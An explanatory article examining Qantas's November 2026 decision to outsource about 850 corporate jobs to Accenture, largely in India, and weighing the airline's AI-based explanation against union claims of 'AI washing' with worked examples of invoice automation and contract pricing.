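# The union challenge to Qantas's AI explanation for 850 job cuts

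## What Qantas announced and who disputes its explanation

On 10 November 2026 Qantas, Australia's largest airline, announced that it would hand part of its office work to the consulting firm Accenture, affecting about 850 jobs in Australia. Accenture's teams in India will do most of the work. Vanessa Hudson, the airline's chief executive, told staff that the move was largely due to the speed at which artificial intelligence is changing how companies operate. The office workers' union replied the same day that Qantas was using AI as an excuse to send jobs to India. Attributing job cuts to AI when the main cause is something else, such as cost-cutting, is known as "AI washing".

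### The terms of the deal

Qantas emailed its staff on the Tuesday morning and issued a public statement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave the main terms in a short report on the statement, *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Qantas has entered a multi-year partnership with Accenture, which will take over some corporate services and deliver most of them from India and some from Australia. Automation and AI will then transform those services further "over time". By Qantas's own account, then, the work moves to Accenture before the new software changes it, and much of the later argument depends on that order.

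International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026) put the "multi-year" term at seven years, but Qantas's statement had no such figure, so the number is best treated as unconfirmed.

The cuts affect Qantas's corporate functions, the office work behind the airline. Finance, procurement (buying from suppliers), human resources and marketing come first, and Qantas expects the first changes to be in place by mid-2027. It is less clear how many of the 850 jobs belong to that first wave. Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) described cuts spread "over the coming years", starting with those four departments. Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026), which drew on an internal memo, tied the reductions to the same four departments and placed the jobs at the airline's head office in Mascot, near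 Sydney Airport. The memo's stated aims were to "simplify" parts of the corporate functions and "reduce duplication". Pilots and flight attendants are unlikely to lose jobs under the plan, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026).

The 850 roles amount to about 3% of the group's 28,000 employees in Australia. That percentage is a little misleading because the 28,000 include pilots and staff who look after passengers. The share must be considerably higher within the departments that Qantas named.

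### What "850 roles affected" means

Qantas used the word "affected", but much of the press used stronger language. *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026), from Australia's national news agency, AAP, said the airline planned to "axe nearly 1000 jobs" and dump 850 positions, partly through mass redundancies. Other outlets wrote that Qantas would cut 850 jobs.

Qantas said it would consult affected employees and their unions before deciding what happens to each person. Hudson also spoke of retraining people and moving them "where possible" into other jobs in the group, including new ones that Qantas is creating in Australia. By this account, 850 is the number of existing roles the plan affects, not the number of dismissals. It also isn't the net change in Qantas's Australian employment, because it doesn't subtract the new jobs.

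The word "affected" should not be taken as reassurance either. The phrase "where possible" commits the airline to no number, and an accounts specialist at head office may not want, or qualify for, a vacant job elsewhere in the group. AAP and The New Daily both reported that some of the roles would remain in Australia. That does not necessarily mean some people will keep their present jobs, because Xinhua reported that Accenture's teams will do the Australian work. A role can therefore stay in Sydney and still leave Qantas, and the person who now fills it may or may not move with it.

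### What can happen to a clerk's job

Speakers on both sides of this dispute use several terms interchangeably. This invented example distinguishes them. A finance clerk at Mascot handles invoices from suppliers. When a caterer bills the airline for meals, the clerk checks the bill against the order and the delivery record, writes to the caterer if the figures differ, and releases the payment once they match.

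Outsourcing means paying another company to do the work, so Qantas would be outsourcing those invoices even if Accenture handled them in Sydney. Offshoring means moving the work to another country, which Qantas could do without outsourcing by hiring its own clerk in India. The agreement with Accenture outsources all the work it covers and offshores most of it, while the rest stays in Australia.

Automation means using software to do tasks that people did, and some of it needs no AI. For decades, finance departments have used programs with fixed rules, such as one that compares the total on a bill with the total on an order and approves every exact match. AI can handle less predictable tasks, such as reading a scanned bill in an unfamiliar layout or drafting the letter to the caterer. Qantas named both automation and AI in its announcement, so not all the software Accenture eventually installs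 will be evidence about AI. Companies also tend to automate one task at a time. Software might approve the clerk's routine bills while a person still handles the disputed ones, and that person could work for Qantas or Accenture in either country.

A clerk's job is redundant when Qantas no longer needs its own employee to do it, even if the work still has to be done. A caterer may send as many invoices as before, and someone in India may be checking each one by hand. If Qantas finds the clerk another position in the group, the clerk has been redeployed and is still employed, although the old job is gone.

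AI washing belongs to a different category because it is a judgement on an explanation. The Reuters report *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026) defined it as attributing layoffs to AI when the primary driver may be broader cost-cutting, such as shifting jobs offshore. Two airlines could treat two clerks identically, but only one airline might be guilty of AI washing, depending on why each acted and what each told the public.

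The charge against Qantas could be true even if AI plays some part. Accenture might automate the invoices in 2029, but the charge would still hold if lower wages were the main reason for moving them in 2027. Evidence that the work went to India doesn't prove the charge either, since a company might send work to a contractor because the contractor is better placed to automate it.

### The parties and their spokespeople

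Qantas is Australia's flag carrier. Its group includes the budget airline Jetstar and had revenue of A$25.5 billion in the year to June 2026. Hudson, the chief executive, has made the airline's case in the public statement and the email to staff.

Accenture is a technology consulting firm that also runs business processes for large organisations, often from offshore locations. Information Age reported that the Australian telecommunications company Telstra set up a joint venture with Accenture in early 2025 to speed up its work on data and AI, and afterwards cut hundreds of jobs. Jose and Chen added that some cuts were within the venture and that some of the venture's work went to India. The parallel with Qantas is suggestive, but a joint venture is a different arrangement from handing over whole office functions, and cuts that follow a deal with Accenture need not all result from it.

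The Australian Services Union (ASU), legally named the Australian Municipal, Administrative, Clerical and Services Union, represents the affected Qantas workers. The two union officials who have spoken most on the matter are Scott Cowen and Angus McFarland. Cowen is Assistant National Secretary, the title the ASU (2026) gave him in its March annual return; the National Secretary is Emeline Gaske. McFarland is secretary of the union's branch in New South Wales, where the Mascot office is located.

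The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) is the national body to which most of the individual unions belong. In *A Message from Angus McFarland*, a note to members on taking up his post, McFarland called it by the usual Australian phrase, "the peak body for unions". The ACTU's secretary, Melissa Donnelly, has treated Qantas as one example of a wider problem that also involves the big banks.

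Two people outside the unions have also questioned Qantas's explanation. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, said she was concerned that big companies were using AI as an excuse to cut jobs. Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, told Reuters that the Qantas decision looked like conventional outsourcing. Gal has no union members to defend or votes to win, which gives his opinion some independence, but he was interpreting Qantas's announcement and cited no inside knowledge of how the airline reached its decision.

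Qantas has not directly answered the accusation of AI washing. When Reuters asked, a spokesperson said the airline would keep consulting the unions and was concentrating on redeploying and supporting the affected staff. The lack of a direct answer is weak evidence of AI washing, because a company in the middle of consultation has reasons to say little whether or not the accusation is true.

In August, the press reported that a plan called "Project iQ" could send up to 1,000 jobs to India. Qantas confirmed that it was talking to Accenture but denied that job losses were in prospect, according to Information Age's *Qantas denies 1,000 job outsourcing reports*. Australian Aviation's *'Keep your word'* (2026) opens with the ASU's first response in November, which was to demand an honest account of what had changed since August.

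### What it would mean for AI to have caused the cuts

Speaking to Reuters, Gal asked why another group of employees must take over the work first if AI is making these jobs redundant.

The New Daily wrote that Hudson "blamed" the pace of AI for the cuts, but the passages it quoted from her email are less explicit. She told staff that the scale and speed of change "in this space" were unprecedented, that leading organisations were already using AI to transform how they work, and that Qantas could not stand still. In these passages she does not say that software can now do the finance department's work. She suggests that AI is connected to the job losses without explaining how.

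Suppose Qantas makes the invoice clerk redundant in 2027. AI might be the direct cause, because a program already handles nearly all the invoices and Accenture is taking over the few that remain. Or the program may not exist yet, and Qantas may be handing the invoices to Accenture because it expects Accenture to build one. The explanation then depends on whether that plan is real and whether Qantas would have signed without it. Less directly, Hudson may have watched other companies reorganise around AI and feared being left behind. AI would then have influenced her through a belief about competitors, even if that belief turned out to be wrong.

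The unions argue for another possibility, that Qantas wanted its invoices processed for less, Accenture's staff in India could do that, and AI was a more attractive reason to give. If so, AI affected the wording of the announcement but played no part in the clerk's redundancy.

These accounts can be partly true together, because a board can want lower costs this year and automation in three years. That is why the word "main" matters in the definition of AI washing. The two sides disagree, usually implicitly, about whether and in what sense AI caused the cuts. Specifically, they disagree about whether Qantas would have moved these jobs, in roughly this number and at roughly this time, if nobody had expected anything of AI.

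## Qantas's case: AI requires a redesign of office work

Qantas made its case in Hudson's email to staff and a public statement on the same day. Hudson argued that AI is changing business at a speed companies have not faced before, and that Qantas runs on tangled old software that nobody designed as a whole. The airline already spends heavily on technology, but the problem remains. It therefore wants Accenture to help simplify its systems, processes and data and to take over some of the work, which automation and AI will then change further. This argument is easier to defend than the simpler claim that AI is taking these jobs.

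### From fast-moving AI to a contract with Accenture

Hudson described the pace of change as "unlike anything businesses have seen in generations", according to Information Age. She told staff that AI was altering how businesses operate, what customers expect and how people do their jobs, and The New Daily reported that she called modernising a "critical next step". AFP's *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace* (2026) reported her prediction that AI would fundamentally reshape the airline business around the world. These claims are about business in general and offer little information about the procurement team at Mascot, though few people would dispute that AI is moving fast.

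Hudson's argument about Qantas itself concerns its software. According to International Business Times, she wrote that the airline depends on systems accumulated over many years, including "more than 1,000 legacy applications" (old software still in use) that were not designed to work together. *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India* (2026), a second-hand report by the Indian news agency IANS, adds that she called these systems "increasingly complex to maintain".

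The 1,000 applications probably cover more than office work. An airline also needs software for bookings, crew rosters and aircraft maintenance, so some of them may have nothing to do with the four departments that Qantas named. Hudson also wrote that every airline has inherited technology in this way, which makes her description more believable. But it also makes the urgency a little less convincing, since competitors must be struggling with the same problem. Still, an airline that solved it early would gain an advantage.

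Qantas says it spends more than A$1 billion a year on technology, or roughly 4% of the group's revenue. Hudson takes the figure as a sign that money alone has not fixed the old systems. But Information Age reported that the total includes a new technology centre in Adelaide, and it does not show how much Qantas spends on keeping old office software running, which would best support her point.

Hudson said Qantas and Accenture would redesign and simplify the corporate functions together, and that the arrangement would let the airline innovate faster and speed up its use of AI. Following one bill helps explain why simplifying might have to come first.

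### Why old systems get in the way of automation

Take the caterer's invoice again, and suppose that five systems hold pieces of what the clerk needs. (The details are invented.)

1. The purchasing system holds the order, which is for 180 meals on a flight to Perth from supplier number 40172.
2. That afternoon Qantas switches to a smaller aircraft, and staff record the change in the flight operations system.
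3. The caterer loads 150 meals. The driver enters them in a delivery system as ten trolleys, under the caterer's trading name.
4. The bill arrives as a scanned page in the name of the caterer's parent company. It charges for 150 meals and adds a fee for the late change. The clerk enters it in the accounts payable system, which handles money the airline owes.
5. Once she approves the payment, it has to appear in the general ledger, the company's master record of its finances, under the right department's budget.

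An experienced clerk might sort this out in a few minutes. She remembers that the two names and the supplier number belong to one firm, and that a trolley holds 15 meals. She looks up the aircraft change and checks whether the contract lets the caterer charge the fee.

A simple program that compares the bill with the order would find 150 meals against 180 and reject a correct bill. To match the records correctly, it would need access to the other systems, a table linking the caterer's different names, and a rule for converting trolleys into meals. If the flight operations system passes on its changes only overnight, the same program could reject the bill on Monday and approve it on Tuesday.

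When systems are connected one pair at a time, each additional system can make the whole harder to manage, because the number of possible links grows quickly. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs among *n* systems, which is 10 for five systems and 499,500 for a thousand. No airline needs nearly that many links, since systems such as catering and payroll don't need to share data. If every system instead used a common format and sent its data to one shared store, a thousand systems would need only a thousand links, and retiring duplicate systems would reduce the number further. The aim of "reducing duplication", which Australian Aviation found in the internal memo, would fit this kind of work, although an employer could also use the phrase for overlapping jobs.

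A language model can help with some of these difficulties. It can read the scanned bill and often match the parent company to the trading name, but it can't tell that the aircraft changed without the flight record. A likely guess is also a poor basis for payment, because an auditor will later want to see why Qantas paid.

So Hudson's technical point was sound, within limits. Software can also operate old programs through their screens, clicking and typing as a clerk does, and AI has made this approach less likely to break. Messy systems make automation slower, more expensive and riskier, but a company can automate a good deal without fixing them first.

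A larger problem is that the old software does not by itself explain the 850 job cuts. Merging five systems is engineering work, and Qantas could hire Accenture to do it while its own clerks kept handling invoices in Sydney. Moving the invoices to Accenture as well needs a separate explanation.

Qantas's best available explanation is probably about knowledge and incentives. Much of the information a program would need, such as the size of a trolley, is in the clerks' memories or habits, and a contractor that runs the process every day will learn it. A contractor that handles invoices for many clients can also spread the cost of building the software across them. If Qantas pays a fixed price, every invoice that Accenture automates adds to its profit, which gives it a strong reason to automate. If Qantas pays for each person employed on the work, Accenture has an incentive not to automate it.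 The reported parts of Hudson's email do not discuss any of this. International Business Times noted that Qantas had not disclosed the contract's value, though the payment terms would be more informative.

### Three claims about AI

A company that cites AI for 850 job cuts could be claiming that AI already does the work, that AI will do much of it later, or that it must redesign office work now to compete with firms using AI.

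In the reported passages of the email and the statement, Qantas does not claim that AI already does the work. It said that Accenture's services would be "transformed further with automation and AI", so the software would come after the handover, the order that Uri Gal questioned. Hudson's most ambitious language was about "fundamentally redesigning" how the work behind the airline gets done, which has yet to happen. Information Age reported that AI and automation would play a central role. When she told staff that AI was changing how people do their jobs, she was talking about businesses generally.

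Qantas said that AI would change the work later, but the prediction is hard to disprove because the company didn't say when this would happen or what share of the roles automation would replace. "Transformed" could mean that software handles nine invoices in ten or that it drafts a clerk's emails. International Business Times reported on the day of the announcement that neither Qantas nor Accenture had said how many of the 850 roles automation would replace and how many would simply move.

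Hudson made the claim about competition most plainly when she wrote that leading organisations were already "well progressed" with AI. She named none of them in the passages that news outlets quoted. One candidate is Qatar Airways, which competes with Qantas for passengers between Australia and Europe. The trade site Consultancy-me.com reported in *Qatar Airways flies in Accenture to lead group-wide AI transformation* (2025) that the airline and Accenture, which is also Qantas's contractor, had set up a programme called "AI Skyways" to improve customer experience, operational efficiency and the group's overall performance. These were aims at the start of the programme, and they do not show that Qatar Airways now runs a better finance department.

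A competitor's use of AI in its back office would hurt Qantas largely through costs, because a competitor with a cheaper office could charge lower fares or spend the savings on its cabins. Hudson came close to saying this in her email, when she told staff that the changes were about modernising the technology and "becoming more efficient", so that Qantas could keep investing in customers and employees. Cost was part of the airline's own case from the start, alongside AI. This does not settle which mattered more, but it means that AI and cost-cutting are not entirely separate explanations.

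News outlets framed the cuts differently. Information Age's headline placed them in an "AI overhaul", and the headline of *‘At a cost’* (2026), from the Perth radio station 6PR, referred to "the reality of AI in the workplace" after the Qantas cuts. Someone who read only these headlines could easily believe that software had already replaced workers, though neither headline states this. AFP's headline was closer to Hudson's meaning, describing an airline rushing "to keep pace with AI". Other headlines left AI out. Xinhua and Australian Aviation both wrote of outsourcing, and iTnews' *Qantas taps Accenture for major IT and data modernisation* treated the deal mainly as a systems project.

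If the charge of AI washing is that Qantas claimed AI was already doing the work, the airline can fairly answer that it never said so. It did not give Reuters that answer, as Jose and Chen recorded, and it does not appear to have published a fuller defence since. The answer would not meet every form of the charge, because a company can give a misleading impression of its main reason for cutting jobs without making a false statement about its software.

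### What Qantas offered its staff

Hudson told employees that the decision was "not a reflection of their contribution or commitment" and apologised for the uncertainty. She offered redeployment where possible, retraining, the prospect of new jobs in Australia, and "ongoing support and care".

The most concrete of the new Australian roles are in Adelaide, where Qantas agreed with the South Australian government to set up a Product Innovation Centre. The Indian Sun, a community newspaper, reported in *Qantas to base new innovation hub in Adelaide* that the centre was projected to bring more than 420 technology-related jobs over several years to the end of 2028. Qantas was already counting the centre in its technology spending when it announced the November cuts, so the centre was not a response to them.

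Even if all of those jobs went to people from the affected departments, they would replace only about half of the 850 being cut. The number of affected workers who get one must be much lower. The Indian Sun reported that Qantas would consolidate its technology and digital teams in the centre, so some of the jobs may be existing ones moved from elsewhere. Qantas also plans to recruit graduates through a partnership with Adelaide University.

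The kind of work is another obstacle. The centre will employ software developers and interface designers, and a finance clerk would need long retraining for either job. She has a better chance of becoming a business analyst, who works out how a process runs and specifies what new software should do. Her years of sorting out caterers' bills would help her in that job. The centre will also employ "product owners", who decide what a software team builds next, and an experienced procurement manager might suit that role for purchasing software. Human resources staff are a more direct match because the centre will have its own HR and administrative employees, but a workplace of about 400 people does not need many of them.

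All these jobs are also more than 1,100 kilometres from Mascot. Qantas may count a vacancy in Adelaide as a redeployment opportunity, but a clerk with a mortgage and children at school in Sydney may not be able to take it.

The rest of the group is growing too. *'We are growing'*, a report by the business news site Capital Brief, described a pledge to add 8,500 people to the workforce by 2030, but warned that corporate teams might be exposed to Hudson's search for efficiencies. AFP reported that Qantas expected up to 31 more aircraft in the year ahead. New aircraft create work for pilots, cabin crew and engineers, and few accountants could move into those jobs. Qantas could therefore hire thousands of people in Australia and still have little to offer the staff it is displacing, unless it provides substantial retraining that starts well before mid-2027.

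## The unions' case: the jobs are going to cheaper workers

The unions start from Qantas's own announcement that people will still do the work after the handover, most of them in India. If one of those workers opens the caterer's bill in 2027, works out that ten trolleys hold 150 meals, and releases the payment, the unions would say that the clerk in Sydney lost her job to that lower-paid worker, not to software. Jose and Chen described this as the general view of Australian unions. The ASU went further and accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs".

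The ASU's laundering metaphor implies that Qantas moved the jobs to save money and knowingly used talk of AI to disguise this. The second accusation is much harder to prove, because it concerns what Hudson and the board believed. They may have sincerely thought that AI left them no choice, even if Accenture's prices were the deciding factor. In that case their explanation would still be AI washing, but not laundering, which requires an intent to hide the real reason.

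### Claims about the cause

The union officials gave no wage figures in their reported statements, and International Business Times noted that Qantas has not said how much it expects to save. Accenture's staff in India almost certainly earn less than accountants in Sydney. But this only shows that Qantas had a motive, and large companies have had the same motive for decades without always acting on it.

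The ASU can also point to offshoring by other companies. In August the supermarket chain Coles announced a multi-year partnership that would move some finance, human resources, marketing and technology roles to Accenture, according to AAP's *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal*. Coles spoke of "seamless, personalised digital experiences". Scott Cowen, the ASU's assistant national secretary, replied that a company with well over A$1 billion in profit was "finding new ways to spend less" on its staff. The union added that Woolworths, another big supermarket chain, had recently sent similar work to India and the Philippines.

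Three of the four departments that Qantas named in November are also on Coles's list, and the contractor, Accenture, is the same. Because the two companies describe nearly the same decision so differently, it is reasonable to suspect that they chose their explanations after making the decision. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Accenture may have sold both companies similar automation programmes, which would explain the resemblance and fit Hudson's account just as well.

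The union already suspected Qantas of moving jobs offshore in 2006, when the airline told staff that it would cut 1,000 management, support and administration jobs by the end of the year. Its fuel bill was rising at the time. Linda White, who then held Cowen's position, called the cuts "a cloak and dagger way of moving jobs offshore", according to Breaking Travel News' *Qantas to cut 1,000 jobs by year end*. If White was right, Qantas wanted to move office work abroad long before it could have attributed job cuts to language models. But a union that suspected offshoring in 2006 would probably have suspected it in November 2026 whatever reason Hudson gave. The accusation alone is therefore weak evidence, and the union's case depends on the facts it can cite.

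The ASU's most direct answer to Hudson, as reported by The New Daily, is that Qantas could have invested in the technology locally. Qantas could use AI in its finance department and keep clerks who know the caterer's habits to check for the software's errors. In reply, Qantas could point to its Adelaide centre and to the advantages a large contractor has in automation. But it does not appear to have said publicly whether it considered keeping the work in-house, or why it decided against it.

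### What a company gains by naming AI

Melissa Donnelly, the ACTU's secretary, was more concerned with accountability. She told Reuters that unions were worried about "the risk of companies using AI simply as a cover" for cutting Australian jobs. If an executive says that she moved jobs to save on wages, people can ask how much the company saved, who approved the move and whether a smaller saving would have been enough. Those questions seem less natural if she says that AI is transforming every business, because the change then sounds largely outside the company's control. Hudson's remark that standing still was not an option has this effect whether or not she intended it.

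Donnelly's wording was more careful than the ASU's. She spoke of a risk and did not accuse Qantas of anything. She named the airline only later, when she said that workers there and at the big banks deserved transparency and genuine consultation.

The ASU officials also warned that other companies could follow Qantas. "If they can get away with it, anyone can," said Angus McFarland, the union's New South Wales secretary. Cowen predicted more cost-cutting and a "race to the bottom", in which companies keep undercutting one another on pay and conditions, if others copied what he called a "failed tactic". In the remarks that Reuters printed, he did not explain where the tactic had failed.

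Part of the complaint about accountability would hold even if Qantas had told the whole truth about AI. The airline would still have chosen this response, this contractor and this timetable, and its staff could still ask it to justify those choices. Only the accusation that AI is a "cover" depends on AI not being the main cause of the cuts.

### Claims about fairness

If leaked board papers proved that AI was the main reason for the cuts, the accusation that Qantas is using AI to disguise the real reason would be false, but several of the unions' other complaints would still apply.

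One argument is about who should bear the burden of new technology. Cowen told Information Age that AI was having "a huge impact on workers across the country", and that the people who had kept the airline running for years should not bear the burden of the change. This argument is stronger if AI is the cause of the cuts. If Qantas merely wanted cheaper clerks, staff are losing their jobs so that it can pay lower wages, and technology has little to do with it.

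Cowen's principle doesn't require companies to compensate displaced workers in full. Qantas could object to such a requirement because new technology often eliminates jobs, and companies would adopt less of it if they had to cover every worker's full loss. Long notice, paid retraining and a guaranteed interview for every vacancy would still shift some of the burden from the clerk to the airline. Qantas has promised retraining, but it hasn't said how much or for how many people.

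McFarland's objection that the airline was sending skills as well as jobs offshore depends on where the work goes. Under the Accenture deal, somebody in India will learn the clerk's job, which wouldn't happen if a program in Sydney replaced her. Once she has left, Qantas would have to recruit and train someone new to bring the invoice work back. Young accountants in Sydney would also have fewer entry-level jobs. These losses follow from offshoring even if Qantas chose it for the sake of AI. McFarland overstated the point when he said that "no Australian benefits from this", since Australian shareholders would gain from any savings and passengers might gain a little too.

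Some critics argued that Qantas owes Australia more than an ordinary company does. Cowen said that sending jobs overseas was "not in the spirit of Australia", a play on the airline's advertising slogan. The Guardian (CPA)'s *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026), a Greens statement reprinted in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, says that Qantas received A$2.7 billion in public funds at the height of the pandemic, partly to keep its workers employed. Readers may disagree about how long such a debt lasts, but the answer doesn't depend on whether AI or wages lay behind the cuts.

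### AI as a cover and AI as a cause

The critics were less consistent about how much AI had to do with the cuts. In *Unions strongly welcome PM’s AI safety regulator and regulation*, on 10 November, the day of the announcement, the ACTU welcomed Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's plan for an AI regulator. It wrote that Qantas would cut and outsource 850 jobs "as the company accelerates its use of AI". It said this followed sackings at the banks NAB and ANZ and the design software company Canva, and criticised big companies for using AI to cut jobs and intensify work. Two days later Reuters published Donnelly's warning about AI as a cover.

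On 10 November the ACTU argued that the Qantas news made regulating AI more urgent. That makes sense only if AI played a real part in the cuts, since AI regulation would have little bearing on a contract that moves invoice work from one group of clerks to another. But the ACTU did not quite say that AI had caused the cuts, because the "as" in its statement can simply mean "while", and it also mentioned outsourcing.

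The position of Barbara Pocock, the Greens senator, is less clear. Jose and Chen quoted her on "AI washing", but in the statement that The Guardian (CPA) reprinted, she twice referred to "AI-driven job cuts", and the "pathetic excuse" she attacked was cost savings. Taken literally, her remarks describe two different pretexts, AI in the quote and cost in the statement.

The trouble may come from the word "excuse", which can mean a false reason or a true reason that isn't good enough. Pocock probably meant the second when she spoke of cost savings, because she objected to profitable corporations cutting jobs at all. She also wanted workers to get a fair share of the productivity gains from AI, which assumes that there will be some.

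The ASU itself had emphasised AI earlier in the year. In February Qantas cut 30 jobs at its Mascot head office. *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI* (Croft, 2026) reported that the ASU said it had heard AI would replace those roles, while the airline said it was simplifying its management. The union wanted to know whether more rounds of redundancies would follow, according to The Age's *Qantas and Union Clash Over Job Security in the AI Era* (2026). In May Cowen wrote to Hudson about her recent comments on AI and cost reductions. *Union demands answers on Qantas AI plans* (Nelson, 2026) reported that he told her AI at Qantas was "not speculative" but an active programme of workforce change directly linked to costs and headcount. By November the two sides' positions had largely reversed, with Qantas citing AI and the union calling it a cover.

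Some of these statements are easy to reconcile. AI can eliminate jobs at one company and be a pretext for cuts at another, so Cowen could consistently say that it was affecting workers across the country while his union denied that it explained the Qantas cuts. The ACTU's statements are harder to reconcile this way, because Qantas was one of its examples.

Cowen had already linked AI to cost reduction in May, so he could say without contradicting himself that Qantas had been looking for savings all year and had found the first of them in India, and that more might come later from software. But if software does later take over the invoices, the worker who loses a job to AI will be Accenture's employee in India, who isn't one of the 850.

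A pretext can also cause job losses. Suppose Qantas would have moved only 400 jobs (an invented figure) if it had to defend a plain offshoring plan, and talk of AI made it confident enough to move 850. The AI explanation would then be a pretext, but 450 people would still have lost their jobs because of it. Donnelly's concern about accountability is similar, since a pretext matters most when it lets a company do something it otherwise wouldn't dare to do.

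But the unions can't use all 850 job cuts to argue both that Qantas used AI as a cover and that AI needs regulating. If AI was "simply" a cover, the cuts aren't evidence of how AI affects employment, and a campaign to regulate AI should leave them out. Hudson was at least partly right about the cause if the cuts do belong in that campaign.

The ASU also has a practical reason to prefer the explanation it now gives. A union can campaign against a contract and ask the company to change it, but campaigning against a technology that seems to be spreading everywhere is much more discouraging. Qantas has its own interest in looking modern, so neither side is neutral, though that doesn't make the ASU or Hudson wrong.

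### What the unions asked for

The ASU demanded that Qantas "keep its commitment", according to Australian Aviation, referring to the airline's assurance in August that it had no plan to offshore Australian jobs. Australian Aviation's *Qantas moves to quell offshoring speculation* reported the union's warning at the time that breaking that commitment would be "a deep breach of trust" with the public. Taken literally, keeping it would mean giving up most of the Accenture deal.

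Its officials also set a more modest goal on the same day. Cowen said the priority was to keep as many of the jobs as possible in Australia, and McFarland spoke of saving as many as possible. Both statements allow for some losses. Unions commonly open with a larger demand and prepare for a smaller one, and the smaller one is probably the better guide to what the ASU expects to win.

Cowen wanted every affected worker to have "a real choice" about their future at the airline, but didn't define the phrase in the reported remarks. A clerk who can pick between a suitable job in Sydney, paid retraining and a redundancy payment has a real choice, but she has much less of one if the only vacancy is in Adelaide. The ASU could press this demand, and Donnelly's call for genuine consultation, without winning the argument about AI. The demand for an honest explanation of what changed after August is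 harder to separate from that argument, because a full answer would have to include Qantas's reasons for the deal.

Other Qantas unions seem to have left the matter largely to the ASU and the ACTU. The Transport Workers' Union, whose members include baggage handlers and other ground staff, does not appear to have commented publicly on the November cuts. When Qantas outsourced its ground handling at ten airports in 2020, the union took the airline to court. The Federal Court eventually fined Qantas A$90 million for illegally dismissing 1,820 people (Smeaton, Head and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court delivers historic $90 million fine to Qantas*).

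The transport union and the ASU criticised the airline that same month in a joint release distributed by Medianet (2025). Emily McMillan of the transport union said that workers needed "real action on decent jobs" rather than "performative words". The court case helps explain why union officials don't accept Qantas's account of an outsourcing decision without proof, but it isn't evidence about AI. The transport union's silence in November 2026 probably means little, because the cuts affect office staff, not its members.

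## Whether software or workers in India will do the work

Uri Gal, the University of Sydney professor who thought the Qantas decision looked like conventional outsourcing, based that opinion on the order of events. His argument is roughly this:

1. Qantas plans to hand the work to Accenture's employees first and to have software transform it later.
2. If software were already doing a job, nobody would need to take it over.
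3. Accenture's employees are taking these jobs over, so software is not yet doing them.
4. AI is therefore not the main reason the jobs are leaving Qantas.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. Qantas itself supplied the first, and Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026) states, "The software comes later." But the fourth step also assumes that AI can cause a job cut only if it is already doing the work. Hudson could reject that assumption because people also act on changes they expect, as the owner of a petrol station may sell up because of a bypass that hasn't been built yet.

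Gal's own conclusion was more careful. Jose and Chen quoted him as saying that people should be "cautious about accepting AI as the primary explanation". He added that a company cutting jobs to save money may face criticism, while one that presents the same cuts as an AI transformation "can appear innovative and forward-looking".

His argument also covers only the jobs that Accenture takes over. If Qantas finds two teams producing the same monthly report and drops one of the reports, nobody in India takes on that work.

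### Why a company might move the work first

Contractors often take over office work as it stands and improve it afterwards, an approach called "lift and shift". For the caterer's invoices, an Accenture employee might spend several weeks early in 2027 watching the Sydney clerk over video and writing down what she does and knows, including that a trolley holds 15 meals. By the middle of the year, a team in India would be processing the invoices in the same old systems. Over the following months, the team would notice that two Qantas departments treat the caterer's late fees differently and persuade them to adopt one rule before anyone built the software.

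By that stage Accenture has a written procedure and thousands of invoices that people have already settled. It can run the software on those invoices and count how often the software reaches the same answer as those people did. Speed is another reason for using a contractor. Telstra International, a division of the telecommunications company, defended its own job cuts by arguing that "transforming these processes internally would take years", according to Information Age's *Telstra International cutting jobs amid AI push*.

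This answers Gal well because it explains why people might have to take over work that a company really intends to automate. It explains less well why those people must be in India. Accenture could write down the clerk's procedure and test its software on her past decisions while she kept working in Mascot.

### How future software can affect today's price

Contractors usually charge for office work by the number of people they assign, by the number of transactions, or by a fixed fee, and many contracts mix these. A long contract may also require the contractor to lower its price each year, even if it has not found a way to use fewer people. The price agreed at signing can therefore depend on savings from software that does not exist yet.

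Suppose, with invented figures, that Accenture bids for a five-year job that needs 100 people in India at the start, each costing A$30,000 a year. If the team never shrinks, labour will cost A$15 million. If Accenture expects software to reduce the team to 80, 60, 40 and finally 30 over the next four years, the job needs 310 years of work instead of 500. Labour will then cost A$9.3 million and building the software A$2 million. Accenture can offer a fixed price of A$13 million and expect a profit of A$1.7 million. A rival that planned no automation would lose money at that price.

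In this example, software due in 2029 lowers the price Qantas agrees to in 2026, and it may determine which contractor wins. Accenture also takes on the risk that the software fails, in which case Accenture will spend A$17 million on a job that pays A$13 million.

Qantas has not published its payment terms, so nobody outside the deal can say whether the real contract works this way, but one reported term is consistent with it. According to Makhana Mornings' *Qantas–Accenture partnership puts India at centre of corporate service delivery* (2026), Qantas says that Accenture will invest an undisclosed amount upfront in data platforms. A contract that only supplied cheaper clerks would not need much investment of this kind. But a contractor can recover the money through its fees as well as through automation, so this is only modest evidence for Hudson's account.

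Accenture seems to expect to automate work like this. Telecompaper's *Accenture, Jio launch USD 480 million JV* reported that Accenture had agreed to form a joint venture with Jio Platforms, an Indian technology company, to develop AI products that automate business operations. The partners expect the venture to open in mid-to-late 2027, about when the first Qantas jobs are due to move. Its products are not yet available, and it may never supply Qantas.

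### A test of cause

Accenture may be sincere about its plans, but they may still have made no difference to Qantas's decision. A better test is whether these jobs would have left Qantas at this time if AI had been neither available nor expected.

In the invented bid, the price is A$13 million with AI and more than A$15 million without it. If the same work costs Qantas A$40 million in Sydney, it signs at either price, and AI only reduces what it pays. If the work costs A$14 million in Sydney, Qantas signs only at the lower price, so the expected software has caused the move even though it is not yet processing invoices.

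AI could also explain only part of the decision. Without it, Qantas might have moved only the finance jobs, in which case AI would explain the other cuts. Or Qantas might have waited until 2030, in which case AI would explain why Qantas acted sooner.

The test can fail when a company has two reasons that would each have been enough. Suppose Hudson would have moved the work for either the lower wages or the AI alone. Taking away one reason alone would not have changed the decision, so the test wrongly suggests that neither was a cause. Asking about both reasons avoids this mistake.

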